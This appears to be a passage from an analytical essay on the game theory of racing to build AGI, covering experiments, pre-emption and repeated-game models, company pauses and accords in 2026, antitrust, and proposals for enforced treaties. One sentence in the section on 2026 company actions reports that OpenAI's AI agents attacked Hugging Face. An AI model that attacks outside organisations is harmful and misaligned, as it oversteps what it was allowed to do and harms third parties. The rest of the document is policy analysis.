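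People who know the theory do not follow it either, at least when the bonus is small. Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005), in *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, invited members of the Game Theory Society to play the original version, with claims from 2 to 100. Each of the 51 entrants submitted one strategy to use against all the others. The experimenters paid one randomly chosen player $20 times his or her average payoff. Of the 45 who chose a single number, three chose 2, 23 chose from 95 to 99, and ten chose 100. Choosing 100 is a mistake in strict theory, because 99 never does worse and sometimes does better. The player chosen for payment had averaged $85 a game, compared with the $2 that the theory predicts.

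The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein asked a similar question online and got answers from about 2,500 people in seven countries. They could claim from $180 to $300, with a bonus of $5. The maximum of $300 was chosen by 55% of them, and fewer than one in seven chose $180. This is weaker evidence than the other two experiments because nobody was playing for real money.

Moro, Auday and Tohmé note that experts usually reject the equilibrium but that a small change to the game reverses the pattern, so it is unclear how far the experts' restraint would hold in other conditions. Basu thinks that altruism, social habits and faulty reasoning explain most people's choices, but he doubts that even clever and completely selfish players would choose 2, and admits that nobody has a good theory of why not.

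Becchetti, Basu and Stanca, in *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, varied each player's bonus separately. Raising only a player's own bonus lowered their claims as much as raising both bonuses. But players with a small bonus also claimed less when the other player's bonus was large. This seems relevant to unequal rivals. A cautious developer that expects to gain little from being first may still bring its date forward because its rival has a lot to gain.

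### What carries over to firms and states

The size of the bonus relative to the range of possible claims seems to matter most in these experiments. Capra and her colleagues' smallest bonus was about 4% of the range and their largest was 67%. The game theorists' bonus was 2%. In the testing example, a bonus of 2 is 18% of the range, so real players might well not go all the way down to one month. But a government that expects the winner to gain lasting military dominance probably values the bonus more than a whole year of testing, so the students who could win or lose 80 cents are the better comparison.

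Companies release AI systems repeatedly, and each can see roughly when the others release theirs. This resembles repeated play, in which players' claims fell when the bonus was large and rose when it was small. The same companies might therefore behave responsibly with ordinary products but recklessly with a system they thought would end the competition. However, the last deployment of a race happens only once, so nobody can learn from it how to play better next time.

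Firms and governments also differ from students. A traveller may not want to let down a stranger for the sake of a dollar, but a board of directors or a general staff has duties to its own side. Groups also tend to make lower claims than individuals do, which is a bad sign because committees make most of the decisions in a race. But the students risked only a smaller payment, and people may be more careful when going too low could cause a catastrophe.

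### When the danger drops out of the decision

Pre-emption means acting early because a rival would otherwise act first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models pre-emption and the danger of catastrophe together. In this model, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy.

Two states are developing AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader pays a cost, I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader gets its value, V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

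- for the leader, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower, −(1 − π)D

The last term of the follower's payoff also appears in the leader's, so it cancels when a state compares the two, leaving a difference of πV − I. Suppose π is 80%, V is 4, I is 1 and D is 20. The leader can expect −1.8 and the follower −4, so each state would rather lead. If D rises to 200, the payoffs become −37.8 and −40, and leading is still better by 2.2.

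With these numbers, a state does better by leading than by following whenever V is above 1.25. But deployment is worth its risks to the leader only if V is above 6.25, and a planner who added up both states' payoffs would wait until V was above 11.25. Tan calls the range from 1.25 to 6.25 the "suicide region", because each state deploys there even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If D is 200, it runs from 1.25 to 51.25.

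Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike normally survives, so its payoff from waiting is zero, and it becomes less willing to strike as war becomes more destructive. Refraining from deploying AGI doesn't protect a state in this way, because its rival's system may destroy it anyway.

The result is even stronger if each state thinks its own system is safer, though at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose a state rates its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 70%. With D at 20, it would prefer to deploy first even if the system were worthless to it (−5 against −6). Greater fear of a catastrophe then makes it more eager to deploy first. Tan calls this the saviour's trap and finds it in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk.

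Tan's comparison leaves out the outcome in which nobody deploys. If both states hold back, each gets zero, which is better than −1.8, so a state that was sure of its rival's restraint would hold back too. If it expected its rival to rush, it would also rush, because an even chance of leading is worth −2.9 and following is worth −4. The suicide region is a trust dilemma, and the catastrophe matters a great deal to a state that thinks its rival might stop. A state would deploy against a rival it fully trusted only above the region, where V is more than 6.25.

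Tan replies that RAND's model describes states before a race begins, whereas this one describes a race in progress, in which each state assumes that its rival is rushing. Governments may think this way, but Tan assumes that they do rather than proving it, and this is the belief a treaty would try to change. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not slow the race, because the winner will still take everything. But a warning shot could slow it by persuading each government that the other has become frightened.

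The size of the catastrophe also has no effect on the outcome only because a state in Tan's model can deploy an instant before its rival. The model assumes that the chance of safety rises with testing time, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose that it is 89% after 11 months and 91% after 12, that V is 4, I is 1 and D, the loss from a catastrophe, is 100, and that two states deploying together have an even chance of leading. If the rival plans to test for 12 months, deploying a month earlier secures the lead, which is worth about 1.2, but the extra danger lowers the state's expected payoff by about 2, so it waits. Deploying a day earlier also secures the lead, and the extra danger lowers the payoff by only 0.06. As in the testing game, the dates keep moving forward only if states can move in small steps. They then stop only when the chance of safety has fallen to 25%, after about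 six weeks of testing, however large D is.

Tan sees evidence that such a slide is under way in OpenAI's May 2024 decision to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future systems. The decision fits the model, but it does not show that OpenAI brought any deployment date forward or acted because of a rival.

### When the danger does slow the race

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) uses these remarks to introduce a model in which greater danger makes the race shorter, unlike in Tan's model.

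Suppose two firms improve their technology at the same steady speed, and each can stop at any time but cannot restart. A firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. The chance of a disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. Each firm therefore chooses when to stop developing, not when to deploy.

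If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the yearly chance of disaster equals the percentage by which another year's progress would raise its profits if its rival stood still. At that point, a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. Reasoning backwards, which leads the travellers to the worst outcome, helps the firms to stop. In one of the paper's numerical examples, competition extends the race from about 1.0 to at most 3.5 units of time, and doubling the danger lowers that limit to about 1.7.

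The two models differ mainly in what a state or firm gains by holding back. In Tan's model it gains nothing, because the rival deploys anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, holding back can make the rival stop, which removes the danger.

This works less well when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. If the delay is too long, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium and disaster is certain. The limit varies, but in one example where a disaster would arrive after one year on average, the firms can still avoid an endless race if the news takes less than 15 years on average. The delay can be this long because the prize for surviving is much larger than anything the firms could earn before the disaster.

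Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster if each firm thinks the other is less than about 9% likely to be rational. From 9% to 17%, the firms may stop together or race for ever. Above 17%, an endless race between two rational firms becomes steadily less likely, and if each thinks the other is 50% likely to be rational, the chance of such a race is at most about 4%. These thresholds are low because the technology in the example is so dangerous, and they would be higher for one the firms feared less.

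Faster news about whether a rival has stopped does not always help. If each firm thinks the other is only 8% likely to be rational, the two can agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it arrives sooner, each firm prefers to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped, and the agreement collapses. A firm is willing to stop first only if the delay is below about seven months.

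In the most worrying variation of the model, the danger remains after everyone has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms are then deterred by how fast the danger is growing, not by how large it already is. Suppose another year's progress would raise a firm's profits by 50%, the firm discounts the future at 10% a year, and the yearly chance of disaster is growing by 10 percentage points a year. If that chance is now 5%, the firm stops, but if it is 30%, the firm continues because it has less of a future to protect. This variation may describe deployment better than the main model does, since a dangerous system already in use does not become safe when its makers stop developing the next one. A treaty would therefore have a better chance if states signed it before anyone had deployed such a system.

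The main model also assumes that stopping is permanent, but a government that closes a project can usually reopen it. Fudenberg and Koh say that if firms can resume, the threat of resuming could either keep a race going past the usual limit or lead both firms to stop sooner.

The testing game and this model are both relevant to what treaty partners should tell each other. Proof that a rival has stopped can help a state stop too, but a state that knows exactly when its rival will be ready to deploy can use that knowledge to deploy a day earlier.

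## Can rivals restrain one another without an enforcer?

Rivals that expect to meet again can punish each other for cheating, so they may be able to keep an agreement that nobody else enforces. Suppose two states decide every year whether to hold back or race. Each gets 3 in a year when both hold back and 1 in a year when both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If they chose only once, this would be a prisoner's dilemma and both would race. Over many years, each can follow a rule called a grim trigger, which is to hold back until the other races and then race every year after that.

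The rule works only if the states care enough about the future. Let δ (delta) be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. A state that always holds back gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3 ÷ (1 − δ). A state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later year, which adds up to 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ). Holding back is worth at least as much as cheating if δ is 0.5 or more. At δ = 0.9, holding back is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14.

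The threat to race is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But the punishment also hurts the state that imposes it, which gets 1 a year instead of 3, and both sides would soon want to forgive and start again. If a state expects to be forgiven quickly for cheating, the threat deters it much less. With δ at 0.9, a milder rule of two years of racing followed by a return to restraint still deters cheating, though one year is not quite enough. Milder rules also do less damage when a state punishes its rival by mistake.

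### How long can cheating stay hidden?

So far we have assumed that the cheat has one year alone before its rival reacts. If the rival takes k rounds to notice, the cheat gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in each round afterwards. Holding back then pays at least as well as cheating only if δ^k (δ to the power k) is at least 0.5. When δ is 0.9, δ^k is 0.53 after six rounds and 0.48 after seven, so cheating pays better if the rival takes seven or more rounds to notice.

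The table shows the longest delay at which restraint is still possible, for this game and for one in which a lone racer gets 9 instead of 5. In the second game, restraint requires δ to the power k to be at least 0.75.

| Weight on the next round | Hidden rounds if a lone racer gets 5 | Hidden rounds if a lone racer gets 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | none |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 5 |
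| 0.99 | 68 | 28 |

Six years is a long time to hide a large AI project, so on these numbers restraint looks fairly easy. A larger prize for racing alone makes restraint harder, as the last column shows. The more serious problem is that an AI race may end before the rival can retaliate.

### A race that may end at any moment

If there is a 20% chance each year that someone wins the race and the game stops, the weight on the next year falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and restraint holds only if cheating stays hidden for no more than two years. If the chance is 50%, the weight falls to 0.45 and the grim trigger does not work at all. These results are too optimistic, because they treat the end of the race as worth nothing, although that is when the winner collects the largest prize.

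The repeated version of RAND's model includes that prize. In each round the two states choose Baseline or Accelerated, and AGI arrives with probability 1 − p, which ends the game and gives the same payoffs as in the one-shot model. With probability p it does not arrive. The states then collect a smaller interim payoff from ordinary progress and choose again. The interim payoff is C for each state if both stayed on Baseline, D for each if both accelerated, and F for a state that accelerated alone. Abraham and colleagues show that a grim trigger can sustain restraint if

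c + (C − D) × p ÷ (1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what a state loses by starting a race, which is the danger c plus the better interim payoffs that both states would have kept receiving. The right side is what it gains from racing alone for one round, which is a chance of coming first and, if nobody does, a better interim payoff.

In the earlier example with A at 10, B at 2, x at 0.3 and c at 1, accelerating brought a state an expected gain of 1.6 and a loss of only 1, so both states accelerated. If C is 0.3, D is 0.1 and F is 0.5, restraint becomes possible when the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 61%. A state that cheats benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives before the rival reacts, but it faces the danger from the race it started whenever AGI arrives. If both states had to choose one speed for the whole race, neither could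 react to the other, and restraint would fail in this example however slowly AGI approached.

A cheater gets a longer head start if the cheating is hidden. Ignoring the small interim payoffs, restraint holds in the example only if the chance that AGI arrives before the rival notices is below 62.5% (c divided by 1.6). If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, restraint still holds when cheating stays hidden for four years, but not for five. If the yearly chance is 50%, it holds when cheating stays hidden for one year, but not for two.

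These figures probably overstate how well restraint would hold, because AGI in RAND's model is no more likely to arrive in a given round if both states accelerate. In reality, a state that secretly accelerated would also bring AGI closer. The model also keeps the chance of AGI the same in every round, although states would presumably expect it to rise as they got nearer. An agreement that had held for years could then fail shortly before AGI arrived. It might fail even earlier if both states saw AGI coming and decided that later punishments no longer mattered. In the extreme case of a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, both states race from the beginning.

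The interim payoffs matter most when AGI is far away. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is then stable if C is greater than D, meaning that both states do better before AGI arrives by going slowly together than by racing together. That could be true of states if racing wastes money or causes accidents. It is less obviously true of companies, whose products may earn more if everyone improves them faster. If D is greater than C, a long wait for AGI gives both sides more reason to race.

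### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

Companies use new systems internally first, so a rival that watches only public products sees each firm as it was some months ago. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh analyze how much this delay matters. Without it, two firms can permanently limit development to the pace of safety research if each prefers that to both racing. This holds at least when the danger is low enough that a firm's best response to a racing rival is to race too. A firm that sped up would then face a racing rival immediately, so it would gain nothing from going first.

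They then suppose that new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag, and that they produce profits and danger only after deployment. A firm that breaks the agreement can race for the whole lag while its rival continues at the slower pace. Once the rival finds out, it races too, but only at the same top speed, so the firm that cheated keeps its lead until disaster strikes.

The longest lag that restraint can survive depends on the danger. Suppose that a year of racing multiplies a firm's profits by about 2.7 if its rival stands still, that both firms' profits rise by about 11% if both race for a year, and that safety research advances at half the speed of a racing firm. The firms discount the future at 20% a year, and the chance of disaster is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give these limits:

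| Yearly rate of disaster when capabilities are ahead of safety | Longest lag that restraint survives |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Restraint fails even with a very short lag |
| 10% | About 8 months |
| 20% | About 23 months |
| 50% or more | Any lag |

The inputs are only illustrative, but the pattern is useful. Secrecy matters most at moderate levels of danger, where both racing and restraint can be stable. Both firms in the model agree on how high the danger is, but real firms may not. A firm that thought the yearly rate was 3% would cheat even if its rival could see all its work.

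An outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh give METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, as an example. To do so, the evaluator would have to report each company's progress to its rivals, or to a body they all trusted, and not only to the company itself.

### Who stops first?

A grim trigger punishes a rival for speeding up. Firms can also agree to stop when a rival stops. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model this case and assume that stopping is permanent. If news of a stop travels slowly, the firm that stops first is stuck with the technology it has while its rival keeps improving and takes its customers, and the danger keeps growing. Each firm would therefore prefer to stop second. Even if news travels fast enough to rule out an endless race, the firms still go too far, by an amount at most roughly proportional to the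 average delay in the news arriving.

If each firm learns immediately when the other stops, one solution is to decide in advance who stops first. The chosen firm picks the date that suits it best, knowing how the other will respond. If being ahead makes only a moderate difference to market share, both firms stop together at the latest date that competition allows. If it makes a large difference, the second firm continues for a while after the first stops. The argument for an upper limit on the race also extends to more than two firms, since each firm that stops knows the others still racing will see it.

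This is encouraging for a small group of companies that watch each other closely, but a company that stops selling new models may still be building them.

### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people respond to a rival in a repeated race. The 340 people who completed the online game were paired at random, and each ran a company developing a new technology.

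In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. A player who chose Unsafe also earned more in that round, whatever the other did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, or half of it in a tie. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

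From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted safer play at 90%. Players' attitudes to risk, which the researchers had measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

The rules may explain why the higher maximum made little difference. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, choosing Unsafe just once is enough to win the whole prize, just as a small lead over a rival earns the whole bonus in the Traveller's Dilemma. Even in the 90% group, choosing Unsafe once carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and it earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for always playing Safe.

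The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. A player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had more than twice the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. In the type of regression they had planned, which allows for differences between pairs, the effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance.

The experiment gives only weak support to the idea behind the paper's title, that players who fall behind are more reckless. In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Leaders were more cautious only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, and this effect was statistically significant in just one of the two full regressions.

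Copying can sustain restraint if both players start safely, but it can also spread a single unsafe choice. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies in a simple model. With a 10% maximum, always choosing Unsafe did best. With a 60% maximum, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and with a 90% maximum, it was to start with Safe and then copy. These results fit the theory of repeated games reasonably well, although the version of the model that best matched the players' actual choices contained a lot of random behaviour.

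The experiment leaves out the most important danger in the AI race, a catastrophe that harms everyone. A setback hurt only the winner, so the only risk a reckless rival posed to a loser was taking the prize. Two players who both chose Unsafe also earned more in each round than two who both chose Safe. The results are therefore better evidence about how people respond to competition than about whether they would cooperate to avoid a shared catastrophe.

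### Language models play the same race

Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, have since played the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often, 17% of the time, followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average of 56%, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

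Players with similar averages still played differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the games by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, but all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two, both of which began with the two players choosing Safe. GPT-5-nano played one of three patterns 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5, like people, reacted mainly to the rival's last move, whereas two of the Gemini models reacted most to the level of risk, and GPT-5-nano reacted most to how far ahead or behind it was.

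It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues examined one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Giving it the arithmetic for each choice raised its share of Unsafe moves from 52% to 61%, although the rules were the same. The frontier models may understand the game much better, but this test of understanding did not include them.

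In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano usually took more risks when it was behind, but it took more when it was ahead if its instructions described it as an executive who liked risk. A government that used language models to simulate a rival's decisions could therefore get a peaceful or a reckless rival depending on the model and the wording of the instructions. These results are weak evidence of how states would behave.

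### Does more competition make firms less safe?

These models' assumptions fit companies better than states, because companies care more about profits and release products repeatedly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how competition between companies affects safety. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as an extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model that adds market structure. Firms decide only once how much to invest in speed and safety, and the incentive to finish first can lead them to sacrifice safety. Because a firm in such a model cannot see a rival cut corners and then respond, only the danger itself discourages firms from cutting corners first.

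Fudenberg and Koh's models allow firms to respond, but competition still makes them go further. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm would stop earliest if its rival never got started. It would stop when more progress was no longer worth the risk to its own profits. A firm with a rival beside it goes further because it also hopes to take customers by getting ahead. In the previous section's example, competition lengthened the race from 1.0 to at most 3.5 units of time. If being ahead had twice as strong an effect on market share, that limit would rise to about 4.7. The most dangerous market is therefore one in which the best system takes nearly all the customers.

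In another example, firms in a larger market stop sooner because they already earn good margins and further progress adds proportionately less. This suggests that a company struggling to pay for its data centres might be less willing to pause than a rich one. But firms in the model know exactly how dangerous the technology is and lose everything in a disaster. A real company with high profits may also have investors who expect those profits to keep growing.

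The models include only the risk of a disaster that ends the industry. They leave out a monopoly's higher prices and the concentration of power that worries Katzke and Futerman, so they don't show that a monopoly is the answer. A national monopoly would also still have foreign rivals.

### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that is far ahead can still pause under such a rule, but no company following it would pause in a close race, where a pause would matter most. The change fits the theory quite well, because an unconditional promise to pause commits a company to hold back even if its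 rivals race, which is its worst outcome in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma.

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people had signed by September. Fudenberg and Koh report that it urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down advanced AI. The signatories asked governments for help because no company could create those tools for its rivals. But employees do not set release dates, and they give up much less by signing a letter than a company does by delaying a product.

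Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. It proposed putting outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking cooperation between countries, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, though nobody forced either company. But letting in an evaluator does not slow a company down, and neither company committed to slowing down on its own.

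Some companies did pause training for a time. OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks after its AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

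These pauses show that companies will accept some delay when their own systems frighten or embarrass them. They are weak evidence that rivals can restrain each other, because none depended on what a competitor did. Competitors did not stop in return either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same week OpenAI disclosed its broader pause. A pause of a few weeks is also little evidence of whether a company would stop for years while its rivals caught up.

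Six companies signed the White House accord at the end of that month, agreeing to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, no Chinese company signed it, and those commitments do not limit how fast a company may move. For a grim trigger to work, each company must know when to retaliate, and that requires a clear line between restraint and cheating, which an accord about internal procedures does not provide. The auditors could still be useful if they told someone outside the company how advanced its unreleased systems were.

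### What the law can and cannot do

Companies in the same country do not have to rely on each other for enforcement, since their government can fine them, and even a small fine may be enough. In the game at the beginning of this section, with δ at 0.9 and cheating hidden for seven years, cheating is worth only 0.9 points more than restraint. A fine of 2 points when the cheating was caught would remove the temptation. A law could also require companies to report their internal systems promptly, which would shorten the time that cheating stays hidden. In the example with a 10% yearly danger, a three-month reporting deadline would be well within the eight-month limit.

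Such a law protects a cautious company from less cautious domestic rivals, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation. Critics suspect that these companies want to protect their profits. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Companies may have both motives. A rule that limited every company's most advanced systems would require some sacrifice from the leaders, whereas expensive paperwork would mostly burden newcomers.

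American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Unless a new law allowed it, a pact among AI companies to slow down could count as such an agreement because it would delay better products, and a good motive might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding that an engineers' association had defended as necessary for public safety. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the association could not defend its ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

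Antitrust law does not rule out every form of cooperation. Shared safety research and common testing standards are easier to defend than a joint decision about release dates. Each company can also slow down on its own and respond to what its rivals do without an agreement. Economists use grim triggers to explain how companies keep prices high without discussing them. But restraint that companies cannot discuss is fragile, because each has to guess what the others regard as cheating. Companies are allowed to lobby jointly for a law, and Congress could exempt a safety agreement from antitrust rules. Ideally, a public body would supervise the agreement so that it did not become an ordinary cartel.

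National law does not solve the problem between countries. The United States can fine OpenAI for training a forbidden system, but it has little power to inspect or fine a Chinese developer working in China, and the Chinese government has the same difficulty with American developers. Each government could make its law conditional on the other's to avoid falling behind, but it would still have to find out whether the other was enforcing its law. If it found a breach, the only punishment discussed so far in this section is to start racing again.

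## How would a threat of force change the decision to race?

A threat of force lets states punish cheating without racing themselves. Whether it deters a state depends on what that state gains from an unpunished violation (G), what it loses if others punish it (L), the chance that they detect the violation in time (q), and the chance that they then carry out the threat (r).

The others punish a violation only if they both detect it and act, which has probability qr (q multiplied by r). A state that cheats therefore loses L with probability qr and gains G the rest of the time. If complying is worth zero, the threat works when

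qrL > (1 − qr)G,

or, rearranged, when qr is greater than G ÷ (G + L).

If G is 10 and L is 40, qr must exceed 0.2 to deter the state. If the state thinks its survival is at stake, G might be 100, and qr must then exceed 0.71. A 50% chance of detection and a 50% chance of action give a qr of 0.25, which is enough in the first case but far too low in the second. If q and r were equal, each would have to be about 85% to deter the state in the second case.

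A heavier penalty can make up for a low chance that it will be imposed. With qr at 0.25, a loss of more than 300 would deter even a state with a G of 100. But other states may be less willing to impose a heavier penalty, so raising L can lower r.

G includes whatever the state expects to lose by complying. A government that suspects its rival of secretly building a superintelligence may think it has to cheat too in order to survive, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone. A threat that was strong enough when the two states trusted each other may then fail.

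The condition also assumes that a punished state keeps none of its gain. But destroying data centres may only delay a project, and *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* models strikes as a loss of compute that postpones a rival's training run. Suppose half of the gain survives the punishment. If G is 10, qr must exceed 0.22 instead of 0.2, which is a small change. If G is 100, the state keeps 50 and loses 40, so it has a net gain of 10 even if punishment is certain.

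A government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would have a negative G and would need no threat to deter it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes roughly this argument. Its example is North Korea, which has never used its nuclear weapons because its leaders do not want to die. The page concedes that a government might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of extinction, and it proposes the threat of force for such cases. The threat is therefore most needed against the states that think they have the most to gain. North Korea is also a less comforting example than it seems, because it built the weapons despite heavy international pressure.

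### Adding a penalty to the race

Suppose a treaty subtracts an expected penalty, P, from the payoff of any state that accelerates in the RAND example with c = 1.

| What the two states do | No penalty | P = 1 | P = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The state accelerates alone | 6.6 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 4 | 3 |

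Once P is above 0.6, a state no longer gains by accelerating while its rival holds back, so mutual restraint becomes stable. But if its rival accelerates, the state still does better by accelerating too, until P is above 1.6. Between these two values, the treaty turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Above 1.6, holding back is the dominant strategy, meaning that a state does better by holding back whatever its rival does.

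A penalty P between the two values still reduces how much the states need to trust each other. A state should hold back if the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than 1.6 − P. This threshold is 90% when P is 0.7, 60% when P is 1, and 10% when P is 1.5.

The upper value, 1.6, does not depend on how dangerous the race is. Even with c at 3, when the game is a trust dilemma without any threat, each state would still race against a racing rival unless P were above 1.6. So a threat can be useful even if Katzke and Futerman are right that the race is a trust dilemma.

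P is the average penalty, counting the cases in which the state escapes punishment. If qr is 0.25, a P of 1.6 requires an actual penalty of 6.4, which is slightly more than the value of mutual restraint.

These figures assume that both states are punished if both race. When the two racers are the United States and China, it is hard to see who would punish them. If only a lone violator is punished, a state facing a racing rival gets 5 by racing and 3.4 by holding back, however large P is. A mutual race therefore remains an equilibrium, and once both states believe the race has started, the threat gives neither a reason to stop. A large penalty still helps by making a state less likely to race first. The trust required falls from 80% when P is 1 to 40% when P is 3 and about 15% when P is 10.

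Smaller countries could not bomb both great powers into compliance, but they might be able to hurt both by withholding supplies. For example, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

### What the proposals would forbid

The best-known call to enforce an AI ban by force came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (TIME, 2023), he called on governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, with no exemption for armies. The cap would fall as training methods improved. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike.

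Yudkowsky also wanted nuclear-armed allies to declare that they would accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that this asked readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than a likely one. The headline is fair about his priorities, since he ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, but he proposed attacking a data centre. He was trying to raise r in the deterrence condition, because a state that fears the violation more than the war is more likely to carry out its threat.

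The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose authors admit they are not experts in international law. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, the draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires states to report runs above 10²² FLOP in advance. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could operate only in declared facilities.

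The version that MIRI published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), keeps these limits and much of the wording. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing power as the agreement would allow. The halt might last for decades. Research into better AI methods has cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year, so a cap on computing power alone would soon permit much more capable systems. The agreement therefore restricts that research too.

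The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the ban to apply everywhere, including in countries that never sign. They acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to agree to any of this.

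Complying would also be expensive. Scher (2025) compared AI with CFCs, the gases that governments banned to protect the ozone layer, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft. The market for CFCs was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion. The comparison is rough because one figure is for a market and the other is for a company's shares, but even a government that wants no military advantage from AI may have a large G.

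Under the MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposal, countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. They would also have reasons to join, such as use of the coalition's computers for safe applications and help with compliance costs. If they stayed out, members could ban imports of their AI services. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept the rules without signing, as it already does with inspections of its nuclear facilities.

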